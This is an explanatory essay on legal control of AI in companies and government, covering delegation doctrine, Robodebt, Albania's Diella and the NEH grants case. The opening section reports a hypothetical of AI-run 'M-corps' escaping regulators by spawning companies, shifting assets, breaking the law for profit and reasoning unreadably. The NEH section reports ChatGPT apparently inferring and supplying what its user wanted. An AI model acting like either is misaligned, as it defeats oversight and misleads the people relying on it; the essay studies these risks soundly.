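A state's usual last resort against a company is to dissolve it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this power solves the problem of controlling AI-run companies, because a state that creates a company can also end it. The argument is persuasive for a single company that stays in one jurisdiction, but less so when software can form new companies faster than officials can dissolve the old ones.

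Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, have studied this possibility and call such businesses machine corporations, or M-corps. In Markovic's scenario, thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already permits decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), and do business in America and Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can reach to sister companies, and creates more companies to hold them.

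Hoel and Aguirre also argue that M-corps would gain a commercial advantage by breaking the law. A human-run company has to weigh the expected profit against the fine and the chance that someone goes to prison, but an M-corp need only consider the fine. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent, since the evidence might lie in millions or even billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning, some of it in forms that people can't read. This scenario is hypothetical, and both authors advocate restrictions. The advantage may also be smaller than they suggest, because executives of law-breaking companies already often avoid prison.

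Delaware's draft would make this kind of copying expensive, though that doesn't seem to be its main purpose. At the $250,000 minimum, a thousand AICs would need $250 million in cash or its near equivalent. Each would also have to name its member publicly, and the presumptions about intent would reduce how much a plaintiff had to search the records. But the draft wouldn't apply to M-corps formed elsewhere as ordinary companies. State bans on AI personhood wouldn't stop them either, since an M-corp doesn't need its software to be a person.

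*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, owned by humans and run by AIs, to make it easier to hold someone responsible when an AI agent causes harm. AI agents can copy themselves, split and vanish, so an injured person may not know which system caused the harm or who is behind it. Because the A-corp would hold the property and make the contracts, the injured person could sue it without identifying which copy of the software had acted, and could trace it to a human owner. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario shows a limit of this approach, since companies can multiply too. The A-corp's safeguard is its human owner, who stays the same person however many companies the software creates.

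Hoel and Aguirre reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Under their proposal, as Markovic describes it, no company could be formed or do business in a jurisdiction unless at least one known person really controlled it and answered for its conduct. They also propose a national register that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, and they would ban AI reasoning that people can't read. They admit that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Argentina's legal representative could easily become a paid stand-in of this kind, with one person signing for hundreds of companies she knows nothing about. Delaware's member would be harder to fake, because it has to put its own capital into the company, but it can do so without ever looking at what the AI decides.

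## Must a public official personally make a government decision?

A company's owners can agree to let software run their business, but a government agency cannot make that choice itself. It has only the powers that a statute gives it, and the statute usually names the person or body that holds them. Even so, the named official rarely has to decide each case personally. Staff may do most of the work, and in several countries software may do all of it if a statute allows. American courts have not settled how the limits on delegation apply to AI, but the Supreme Court's latest ruling on private advisers suggests that an official's approval can be enough even when it is nearly automatic.

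### Four American limits on delegation

Suppose Congress tells a federal agency to set a safe limit for explosive dust in grain silos, and the agency has an AI system study accident reports and the cost of ventilation. The head of the agency might then sign a limit that the AI recommends, or the agency might let the AI's figure bind silo owners as soon as the system publishes it. American law has four separate restrictions that could apply, and the AI's role matters more under some than others.

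One limit is that a statute letting an agency make rules must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide it, because the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. The US Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) shows that this requirement is easy to meet. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute says only that the payments must be "sufficient", but the Court held, by six votes to three, that this word sets both a minimum and a maximum. An instruction to set a "safe" dust limit would probably pass too. The result would be the same in both versions, because the doctrine tests Congress's instructions, not the agency's methods. A new question would arise only if Congress gave the power directly to an AI system.

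Another limit, the private nondelegation doctrine, bars the government from giving government power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry, including their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a replacement statute under which coal companies only proposed minimum prices, and an agency could approve, reject or change them.

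In *Consumers' Research*, the Court extended that second ruling. A private non-profit company estimates the telephone fund's costs each quarter and adds up the carriers' revenue forecasts. The FCC uses these figures to calculate the percentage of revenue that each carrier must pay, which was 25.2% in early 2022. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court replied that it is enough if such recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". It also doubted that a low rejection rate proves inattention, because the company might have settled disagreements with the FCC informally before submitting its figures, or its task might have been too narrow to cause many disagreements.

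Read literally, that sentence would let the head of the silo agency approve every limit the AI recommended without reading any of them. But the case itself involved a narrower delegation. The company couldn't make policy and had to refer unclear questions to the FCC, and anyone it wronged could ask the FCC to consider the matter afresh. A court could distinguish the case because deciding how much preventing an explosion is worth, as the AI does, is quite different from adding up forecasts.

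If the AI's limit takes effect without approval, the doctrine applies only if a private party is involved. The AI's supplier is a private party, though the AI itself is not. A supplier that controlled the model's settings and also sold equipment to silo owners would be troublingly similar to the coal producers. If the agency's own staff ran the model, no private party would be involved and there would probably be no violation.

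An agency might let the AI's figure take effect unless an official objects within two weeks. The FCC's rules similarly treat the payment percentage as "deemed approved" after 14 days. The Court accepted this because the FCC had already reviewed the figures and set the percentage before the 14 days began, so the ruling gives little support to an agency that relies on silence alone. However, the Court also ruled that if Congress's instructions and the agency's reliance on an adviser are each lawful, a challenger can't argue that the two together are unconstitutional.

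Statutes, not the Constitution, limit subdelegation, in which an agency passes on power that Congress gave it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the FCC had let state regulators decide which parts of their networks local telephone companies had to lease to competitors. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency may generally pass decisions to its own subordinates but needs Congress's permission to pass them to an outsider, even another government. When an outsider decides, the public can't easily tell whom to blame, and the outsider may not share the agency's priorities. Agencies may collect facts and advice from outsiders, but the court warned that they may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call it taking advice.

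An AI is neither a subordinate nor an outsider in the usual sense. A court that regarded it as office equipment would say that the agency itself had set the dust limit, even if nobody signed it. That position is hard to defend if nobody at the agency chose the figure or knew what it would be. A court that compared the AI to an outsider would ask whether Congress had authorised the arrangement, which Congress plainly hadn't considered when it wrote most statutes.

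The appeals court's warning about rubber stamps can coexist with the Supreme Court's lack of interest in how freely an agency approves, because the appeals court was interpreting a statute and the Supreme Court was applying the Constitution. Someone who objects that an official merely signed an AI's rule therefore has a better argument under the statute than under the Constitution, if they can prove that this happened.

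Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, the President appoints senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President alone, the courts or department heads appoint junior ones. The clause covers people who hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority under federal law. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that this included the SEC's in-house judges, who ran hearings and issued decisions that became final if the commission declined to review them. SEC staff had chosen these judges, but the commission itself should have done so, so the investment adviser who brought the case got a new hearing before a different judge.

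Software that did those judges' work would have no valid appointment and could not take the oath that the Constitution requires of officers. The government might argue that the clause doesn't apply because software holds no position and the official who deployed it makes the decisions. A court would have good reason to reject that argument, since it would let an agency avoid the clause by replacing its officers with software. An AI whose recommendations always need an officer's signature raises less difficulty, because an officer has at least formally exercised the power.

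*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) suggests that an official may not even need to sign each decision. Patent judges were making final rulings that no senior officer could review. The Supreme Court fixed this by giving the director of the Patent Office the power to review their rulings, and said the director need not review every one. An agency could argue that an AI's rulings are lawful so long as a properly appointed official has the power to overturn them. The comparison is imperfect because the patent judges were validly appointed as junior officers, and an AI would not be.

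### Proving that nobody read the file

The first *Morgan* case, in 1936, held that "the one who decides must hear", which appears to require much more than approval. The rule covers only proceedings that resemble a trial, so it would not help the silo owners, though it could help someone whose licence an agency had revoked after a hearing, or whose benefits it had stopped. The Supreme Court's later *Morgan* rulings made the rule very hard to enforce.

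In 1936 the Court had only assumed, not found, that the Secretary of Agriculture ignored the evidence about stockyard fees, because the government had persuaded the trial court to strike out the allegation before anyone could test it. When the case went back, the Secretary, Henry Wallace, testified that he had dipped into the enormous record "from time to time to get its drift". He had read the livestock agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral argument. His staff had drafted the findings, which he discussed with them and signed after changing a few of the rates.

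The Court did not object to any of that in 1938, but it set Wallace's order aside because the agents had never had a fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them. It also said that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing that the law required. In 1941, after the agents' lawyers had questioned Wallace at length about how he had studied the record for a later order, the Court said more bluntly that he "should never have been subjected to this examination", any more than a judge should have to explain under oath how he reached a decision.

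People therefore have a right to a decision-maker who has considered the evidence, but they usually can't question the one person who knows whether that happened. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a Memphis park, the Court recognised two exceptions. Officials may have to testify if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if they left no findings for a court to review. An AI makes the second exception less useful, because it can produce findings for every case at almost no cost. (Whether an agency can offer an AI's reasons as its own is a separate matter.)

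The first exception may become more useful because software keeps better records than offices did in the 1930s. A case-management system can log when an official opened an AI's draft, how long it stayed open and what changed before she signed it. If the log showed that a referee under Nevada's plan for unemployment claims had approved ninety AI-drafted rulings in an hour, a court might well consider that a strong enough showing to let the claimant question her. The claimant would first have to get the log, though, and agencies tend to resist disclosing how they deliberate.

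A less extreme log would prove little, because not much was expected of Wallace. An official who reads an AI's summary of the evidence and both sides' arguments has done roughly what he did. But if the summary leaves something out, an official who reads only that summary is in a weaker position than Wallace, who could compare his staff's account of the case with the agents' own.

### The case for automating more

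Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued in *Regulating by Robot* that American law already allows a great deal of automation. They considered both software that decides individual cases ("adjudicating by algorithm") and software that chooses rules ("regulating by robot").

They base their argument about Congress's delegations on how machine learning worked at the time. An algorithm needs a goal in mathematical form, such as minimising a weighted total of injuries and costs, so officials must state their policy more exactly than most statutes do. An algorithm also has no business of its own to favour, so the conflict of interest in *Carter Coal* doesn't arise. On subdelegation, they compare algorithms to measuring instruments such as thermometers, which an agency can rely on without delegating anything to them.

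This comparison suits a model that predicts which silos are most likely to explode, since officials still decide what to do about them. It doesn't suit a system that chooses the dust limit, because that choice depends on how much a community should spend on ventilation to save a life, which no instrument can measure. The argument about mathematical goals is also out of date. An official can now ask a general-purpose model to "recommend a safe limit", an instruction no more exact than the statute, and the model will choose a trade-off between cost and safety that nobody at the agency has stated.

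Even with older software, officials did not always make the choices that ended up in the code. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron described how programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. The programmers had no authority to change the state's policy, but their code determined what claimants received. In 2021 Citron and Ryan Calo added that agencies have broad powers partly because of their expertise, so an agency that buys its judgment from a supplier weakens its legitimate claim to those powers.

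Supporters reply that critics compare AI with an ideal official. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point to well-documented errors and biases in decisions by individuals and groups, some of which have led to tragedies. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) suggests that responsible use of algorithms might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than current practice does. These arguments are persuasive about accuracy, but they don't settle who has the authority to decide. The state regulators in *U.S. Telecom* might have known their local networks better than the FCC did, but they still lacked the power to rule on them.

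Agencies had also done little that would test the theory. The American law professor Bernard Bell (2021) found that they generally used these tools to help their own officials. The SEC's ARTEMIS system, for example, sifts company announcements and market movements to find repeat insider traders, and an official then reviews the output and decides whether to take it further. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is most likely to succeed in court for systems like this, but nobody seriously doubts that such systems are lawful.

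Coglianese and Lehr want agencies to keep ways for officials to engage "empathically" with the public. But an agency could do this without using human judgment to decide cases. For example, a claimant could talk to a sympathetic person at the benefits office while software decided her claim.

### Acting in the minister's name

British law has long accepted that ministers don't personally make most of the decisions that statutes assign to them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company objected to the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Greene said that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all personally. When a responsible official of the department decides, the law treats the decision as the minister's own. On the usual view, this isn't delegation, because the official acts as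 the minister. If a minister leaves an important matter to someone too junior, he must answer for it in Parliament.

Lord Greene's reasoning fits poorly with any argument by a department that software can act as the minister in the same way, because he was describing officials who work under a minister's authority and can be trusted with responsibility. Parliament does not seem to have relied on *Carltona* for computers either. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly lets a computer make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions if one of his officers is responsible for its operation, though that officer doesn't have to look at any particular decision.

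Ministers must exercise some powers personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the order detaining him, and the court held that the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally, partly because detention without trial is so serious. Parliament legislated in 2023 to reverse the ruling's effect on such orders. The reasoning is still a useful guide to when judges may require a particular person to decide, and a court that rejected a junior minister as a substitute would be very unlikely to accept a computer.

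### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia's decision in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) came closer than any of these to requiring human thought. A taxpayer owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After some telephone calls, an officer typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43. The letter described this as a payout figure that included interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out.

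Joseph Pintarich relied on the letter when he borrowed from his bank, and he paid the full amount on time. The tax office later said it had made no decision about the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part. The officer testified that he had not meant the letter to deal with interest. He had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

The court sided with the tax office by two judges to one. All three thought the letter, on its natural reading, accepted the payment in full settlement. But the majority held that a decision generally requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest, the letter was not a decision to cancel it. The majority conceded that this might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

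Justice Kerr, dissenting, warned that the usual picture of a decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He argued that an official with authority who sends out something that looks like a decision should not be able to disown it later by pointing to what he was thinking, because otherwise nobody, including the bank that had lent the money, could safely rely on a government letter. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had too little prospect of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

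The requirement of a mental process protected the tax office here, although it sounds like a protection for the public. An agency whose AI granted a tax refund by mistake could invoke the case to take the refund back. People might also find it harder to challenge an unfavourable automated letter in a court that could review only "decisions". Kerr's approach would hold the agency to its software's output. This gives agencies a stronger reason to check that output before sending it, even though it doesn't require a human to think about each case.

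The majority described its rule as a general statement that might not apply to every issue, and the case involved a form letter, not a system designed to make decisions. An official who reads an AI's recommendation and agrees with it has still gone through a mental process, perhaps a very short one. Parliament can also remove the requirement. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decisions count as the agency's. Australian social security and migration laws contain similar provisions.

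Such provisions settle who made a decision, but they can't make an unlawful method lawful, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she was out of work and entitled to benefits. The system then required her to disprove the debt or repay it. The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people before conceding in court in 2019 that income averaging could not by itself establish a debt.

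A human clerk who did the same arithmetic would have produced the same unlawful debts. But the scheme removed staff who had previously looked into such mismatches, and a person who telephoned an employer might have found the real dates of work. More senior people also had a chance to stop the scheme, because government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not fit the legislation.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia create a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Agencies would have to tell people in plain language when they used automation, give them a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules in the software. The government opened a consultation on such a framework in late 2024. A separate privacy reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. It requires agencies and many businesses to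 disclose in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make, but neither this reform nor the recommended framework would require a human to make those decisions.

### Where discretion begins

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, and a margin of assessment is room to judge whether they are met, as when an examiner grades an essay.

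German law could allow full automation of a vehicle tax bill that follows from engine size and emissions, but not of a street festival permit that the authority "may" grant after weighing the residents' sleep against the organisers' plans. The law reserves that weighing for people, even if an AI might produce a sensible answer, perhaps a better one than a tired official would.

The legislature can make exceptions to that reservation in other statutes, because section 35a is an ordinary statute. The section also covers only fully automated decisions. If an AI weighs up the festival and an official clicks to approve the result, the authority can say that a human decided. The section doesn't specify how much the official must do, so an authority could try to satisfy it with the kind of formal approval that the US Supreme Court accepted from the FCC.

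France's Constitutional Council was more concerned with whether officials control the system. In June 2018 it upheld a law that allowed public bodies to make some decisions about individuals solely by algorithm, partly because of safeguards such as a right of appeal to the administration and a ban on using sensitive personal data. But it also required the responsible body to master the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. An algorithm therefore can't be the sole basis of such a decision if it can revise its own rules without that body's control and validation.

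Many AI systems don't learn after release, so a French authority could argue that a fixed version of a large language model does not revise its own rules. The authority would still struggle with the duty to explain, because the model's "rules" are billions of numerical weights, and its makers can't fully explain how they produce a particular answer. The authority could perhaps validate each new version by testing it, but it couldn't use good test results to explain why a particular family lost its housing allowance.

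These national limits apply alongside Article 22 of the GDPR and, like it, mostly concern decisions about individuals. Neither the German nor the French rule would necessarily cover an AI that drafted general regulations or advised a minister on which hospitals to close, even though such an AI might affect far more people.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet and said it would take over decisions on public tenders to keep corruption out of them. Albania's information society agency had developed the system with Microsoft. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), Diella was formally named Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence.

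On 12 September the president, Bajram Begaj, signed decree no. 331, which appointed Rama as prime minister. Article 2, as AI World translates it, provides that he "also exercises the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella, so the decree gave Diella itself no job. Asked whether the arrangement violated the constitution, Begaj "stopped short" of calling Diella's role a ministerial post, according to Newsday (2025). The German broadcaster DW reads Article 100 of the constitution as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person.

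Thirty-nine opposition MPs asked the Constitutional Court to strike down Article 2 and a related sentence in the decree that appointed the rest of the cabinet. They argued that the decrees had created a new ministerial structure with no legal basis. A majority of the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. The decrees remain in force, according to *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (Albanian Daily News, 2026).

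The government won mainly because the court found no ground on which it could review the decrees. The court considered three grounds, according to its announcement, reproduced in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). It can review general legal rules, but these provisions affected only the prime minister. It can settle disputes between state bodies over their powers, but the members of parliament were not a party to such a dispute or directly harmed by one. It can also rule on whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office, but Diella doesn't hold one.

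The court published its full reasons on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described Diella as a program that the government uses to process data in public procurement, with no legal capacity or rights of its own. It is neither a minister nor a ministry, so the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to it. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

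The eligibility argument is somewhat circular. DW reads the constitution as allowing only humans to be ministers. On that reading, Diella isn't a minister because it isn't human, so nobody can use the eligibility rules to object to its being called one. An American agency could similarly argue that software can't be an officer under the Appointments Clause and therefore needs no appointment. The Albanian court limited the consequences by adding that the use of a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. If the court is right, Diella cannot lawfully award a contract, whatever Rama announced.

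The decree therefore makes Rama responsible for Diella's existence and operation, and he answers to parliament for it. The public body that awards a particular contract should be responsible for that contract, since the court's reasoning doesn't change the body's powers. A builder who lost a tender because Diella misread its bid would presumably have to challenge the public body's decision, because it can't sue a program that has no legal capacity.

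It is less clear whether anyone at that body would have examined the bid. The Albanian lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that existing laws don't define how AI may operate in government or who is legally accountable for what it does. DW also reported that the government had given no details of human supervision. The court's ruling doesn't settle these questions. If an official signed every award that Diella recommended, the power would legally remain in human hands, but the ruling, as reported, doesn't specify whether that official has to read the bids.

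## Can an agency give an AI's reasons as its own?

Under current American law, an agency probably can give an AI's reasons as its own if they fit the evidence and an authorised official adopts them before acting. Courts mostly review the agency's written explanation and seldom ask who came up with it, though they make an exception when the stated reasons were not the real ones. In May 2026 a federal judge struck down the cancellation of more than a thousand humanities grants that officials had labelled with ChatGPT's help. She decided the case on other grounds, so no ruling yet settles whether an agency can rely on good reasons that an AI wrote and an official adopted.

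### Four tests of an agency's reasons

The Supreme Court explained what makes a decision "arbitrary" in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department had ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. It dropped the requirement in 1981 because most carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could easily detach, which made the safety benefit doubtful. The Court held that this did not justify dropping the whole rule, because the department could have required airbags instead and had not discussed that option.

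Under *State Farm*, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or if it has "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem". It also acts arbitrarily if its explanation contradicts the evidence, or if the result is too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of opinion.

Courts apply these tests to documents, although the tests are phrased as if they were about thought. The department would still have lost if officials had spent a year thinking about airbags and written nothing down. If an AI had drafted a fair paragraph on why airbags alone were a worse choice, the department might have won on that point, even if no official had ever considered it. Language models are fairly good at finding an option that a draft omits, so they could save agencies from many of these defeats.

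Courts also hold an agency to the reasons it gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares during a reorganisation, and the SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for shares in the new company. The commission thought judge-made rules about fiduciaries required this. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and it would not uphold the order for some other reason, because Congress had given that judgment to the commission and not to the courts. The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own experience, and won in 1947.

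*Chenery* stops an agency from asking an AI for better reasons once somebody has sued. Its requirements before then are less clear. Read narrowly, it is about timing, so any reasons the agency adopted when it acted will count, whoever drafted them. Read more broadly, it is about who exercised the judgment, so reasons that no official has worked through are open to much the same objection as reasons that a lawyer invents for the trial. Courts have rarely had to choose between these readings, since somebody at the agency always had to write the explanation. AI also makes losing in court less of a setback, because an agency that has to reconsider could have a new explanation the same afternoon.

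An agency making a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, and explain the rule it adopts. Courts have interpreted this to mean that the agency must answer significant comments, roughly those that could change the outcome if they were right. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), the Food and Drug Administration had ordered processors to heat smoked fish enough to prevent botulism. Commenters objected that the required heat would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. The agency never answered, and a federal appeals court refused to enforce the rule against a whitefish producer. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended an air pollution plan for 23 states because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not properly addressed whether its limits would still make sense if some of the states dropped out.

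The statute requires officials to consider the comments, but a court can see only whether they answered them. Companies and campaigners can easily use AI to produce 40,000 comments, and an agency could use it to draft replies to them all overnight. Those replies might be better than the ones an overworked office writes now, but a system told to defend a draft rule will find an answer to nearly any objection, including one that should have changed the rule. An agency that took the duty to consider comments seriously would also ask the AI which comments were right and have someone read those.

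In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court sent a decision back to an agency because the stated reason seemed contrived. Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Secretary, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court accepted that the evidence could support his choice. But documents showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department willing to request it. The Court held that the law requires agencies to give "genuine justifications for important decisions", and that judicial review would otherwise be an "empty ritual".

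Under *Commerce*, courts can examine the thinking behind the text, but only to check whether the stated reason actually motivated the official. Officials may have other motives that they don't mention. Courts still normally refuse to question officials about their reasoning, as the *Morgan* cases required, and the evidence against Ross was unusually strong.

An official breaks this rule if she decides to repeal a regulation as a favour to an industry, asks an AI for the best public-interest case for repeal, and signs the result. A breach is harder to find if she asks the AI what to do, reads the answer and believes it, because she isn't hiding a different reason. She may hardly have a reason of her own, though, and the Court has not dealt with that situation.

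### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museums and books. By statute, its chairperson awards grants after hearing from a council that includes 26 private citizens. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Two groups of scholars and writers sued, and on 7 May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH* describes in detail how officials chose which grants to cancel.

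President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff responded by rating grants from the Biden years high, medium, low or not applicable, by how closely they related to DEI and similar subjects. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President, met NEH's leaders and soon took over the review. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government, run a grant programme or assessed humanities research before joining the administration.

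Fox wanted more grants to cancel, so he went through those that the staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no followed by an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither man read the grant applications.

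ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience and for repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also answered yes for digitising old Boston Pops concerts, because this would share "valuable cultural heritage". It classified a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a reading programme for veterans in West Texas, because that programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox was looking for and supplied it.

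Fox copied these answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the lists he sent to NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written them, and later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he wrote that DOGE should spare any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Fox sent the notices from an email account outside the agency, and they ended with McDonald's signature, which someone else had typed with his permission.

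The grant holders got form letters stating that their grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. These reasons were vaguer than ChatGPT's. In that sense, the government relied on the AI's reasons privately but never gave them as its own.

The ChatGPT answers emerged only because the plaintiffs disputed the administrative record, the file of everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how anyone had chosen the grants. McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this record was incomplete, and the government then handed over about 3,700 more documents. Her opinion lists the use of generative AI among the things the original file had wrongly left out. If other judges agree, people who challenge an AI-assisted decision will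 have a good argument for seeing the prompts.

### What the grants ruling decided

The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination in the labels. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify a single grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had done "any meaningful review" of whether the rationales made sense.

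Fox also defended some of ChatGPT's labels under oath. ChatGPT had labeled as DEI a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black people during Reconstruction. Fox agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI's classifications in its official actions, they become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

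Three grounds decided the case:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because they penalised grants for their perceived viewpoint or their association with the Biden administration. The government had cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it considered them related to DEI.
- They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to select grants.
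- DOGE had no statutory authority to cancel NEH grants at all.

The plaintiffs also claimed that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, but this was not among the grounds for McMahon's final ruling. In July 2025 she had thought the claim likely to succeed to the extent that it rested on the First Amendment violation. She ultimately left it undecided because the plaintiffs had already won all the relief it could bring them, and because two emergency orders from the Supreme Court had made it doubtful whether her court could hear such claims about grants.

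The judgment therefore does not establish that ChatGPT's rationales fail the *State Farm* tests, although the one about the Boston Pops seems very unlikely to pass. It also does not establish that agencies are barred from using a chatbot to sort grants. If officials with the power to decide had used a tool with a lawful criterion, none of the three grounds would have applied.

The ruling on DOGE's authority comes closest to requiring human judgment. McMahon called McDonald's name on the letters "a fig leaf", because Fox and Cavanaugh had overruled him and he could not explain why some grants were kept. The Supreme Court accepted nearly automatic approval in the telephone fund case, but nobody in that case suggested that the agency had tried to refuse and failed. At NEH the main fault was that the wrong people decided. If McDonald had run the prompts himself, believed the answers and signed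 the letters, the objection to DOGE's authority would have disappeared. He would still have faced the constitutional claims and the question whether the statute let even a chairperson cancel grants on such grounds.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices, but not to pay out the money immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the case was still listed as ongoing in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The plaintiffs have separately appealed over closed NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS, the scholarly federation the case is named after. That appeal does not concern the rulings about ChatGPT.

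### Regulations drafted by Gemini

The Transportation Department, which lost the *State Farm* case, has planned to let AI write much longer explanations than Fox's. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department intended to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. According to meeting notes, he said the department wanted rules that were "good enough" and did not need them to be perfect or even very good.

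Some staff feared that a tool known for making mistakes would miss things, and that people could be hurt. The department's rules cover the safety of aircraft and gas pipelines, and writing them takes knowledge of the engineering, the statutes and earlier court decisions. At a demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. Another recalled the presenter saying that much of a rule's preamble is "word salad" that Gemini could write.

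An agency gives its reasons and answers comments in the preamble, so courts read that part most closely. Neither *State Farm* nor *Chenery* forbids an agency from drafting it with Gemini. But a preamble that cites a nonexistent study or misses an obvious alternative would fail in court, and the agency would have to start again.

The 30-day target also makes it harder for staff to find such errors before publication. Zerzan's remarks might help a challenger too, but probably not much, because they suggest indifference to quality, while *Commerce* requires evidence that the stated reason for a particular rule was not the real one.

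### Good reasons, briefly read

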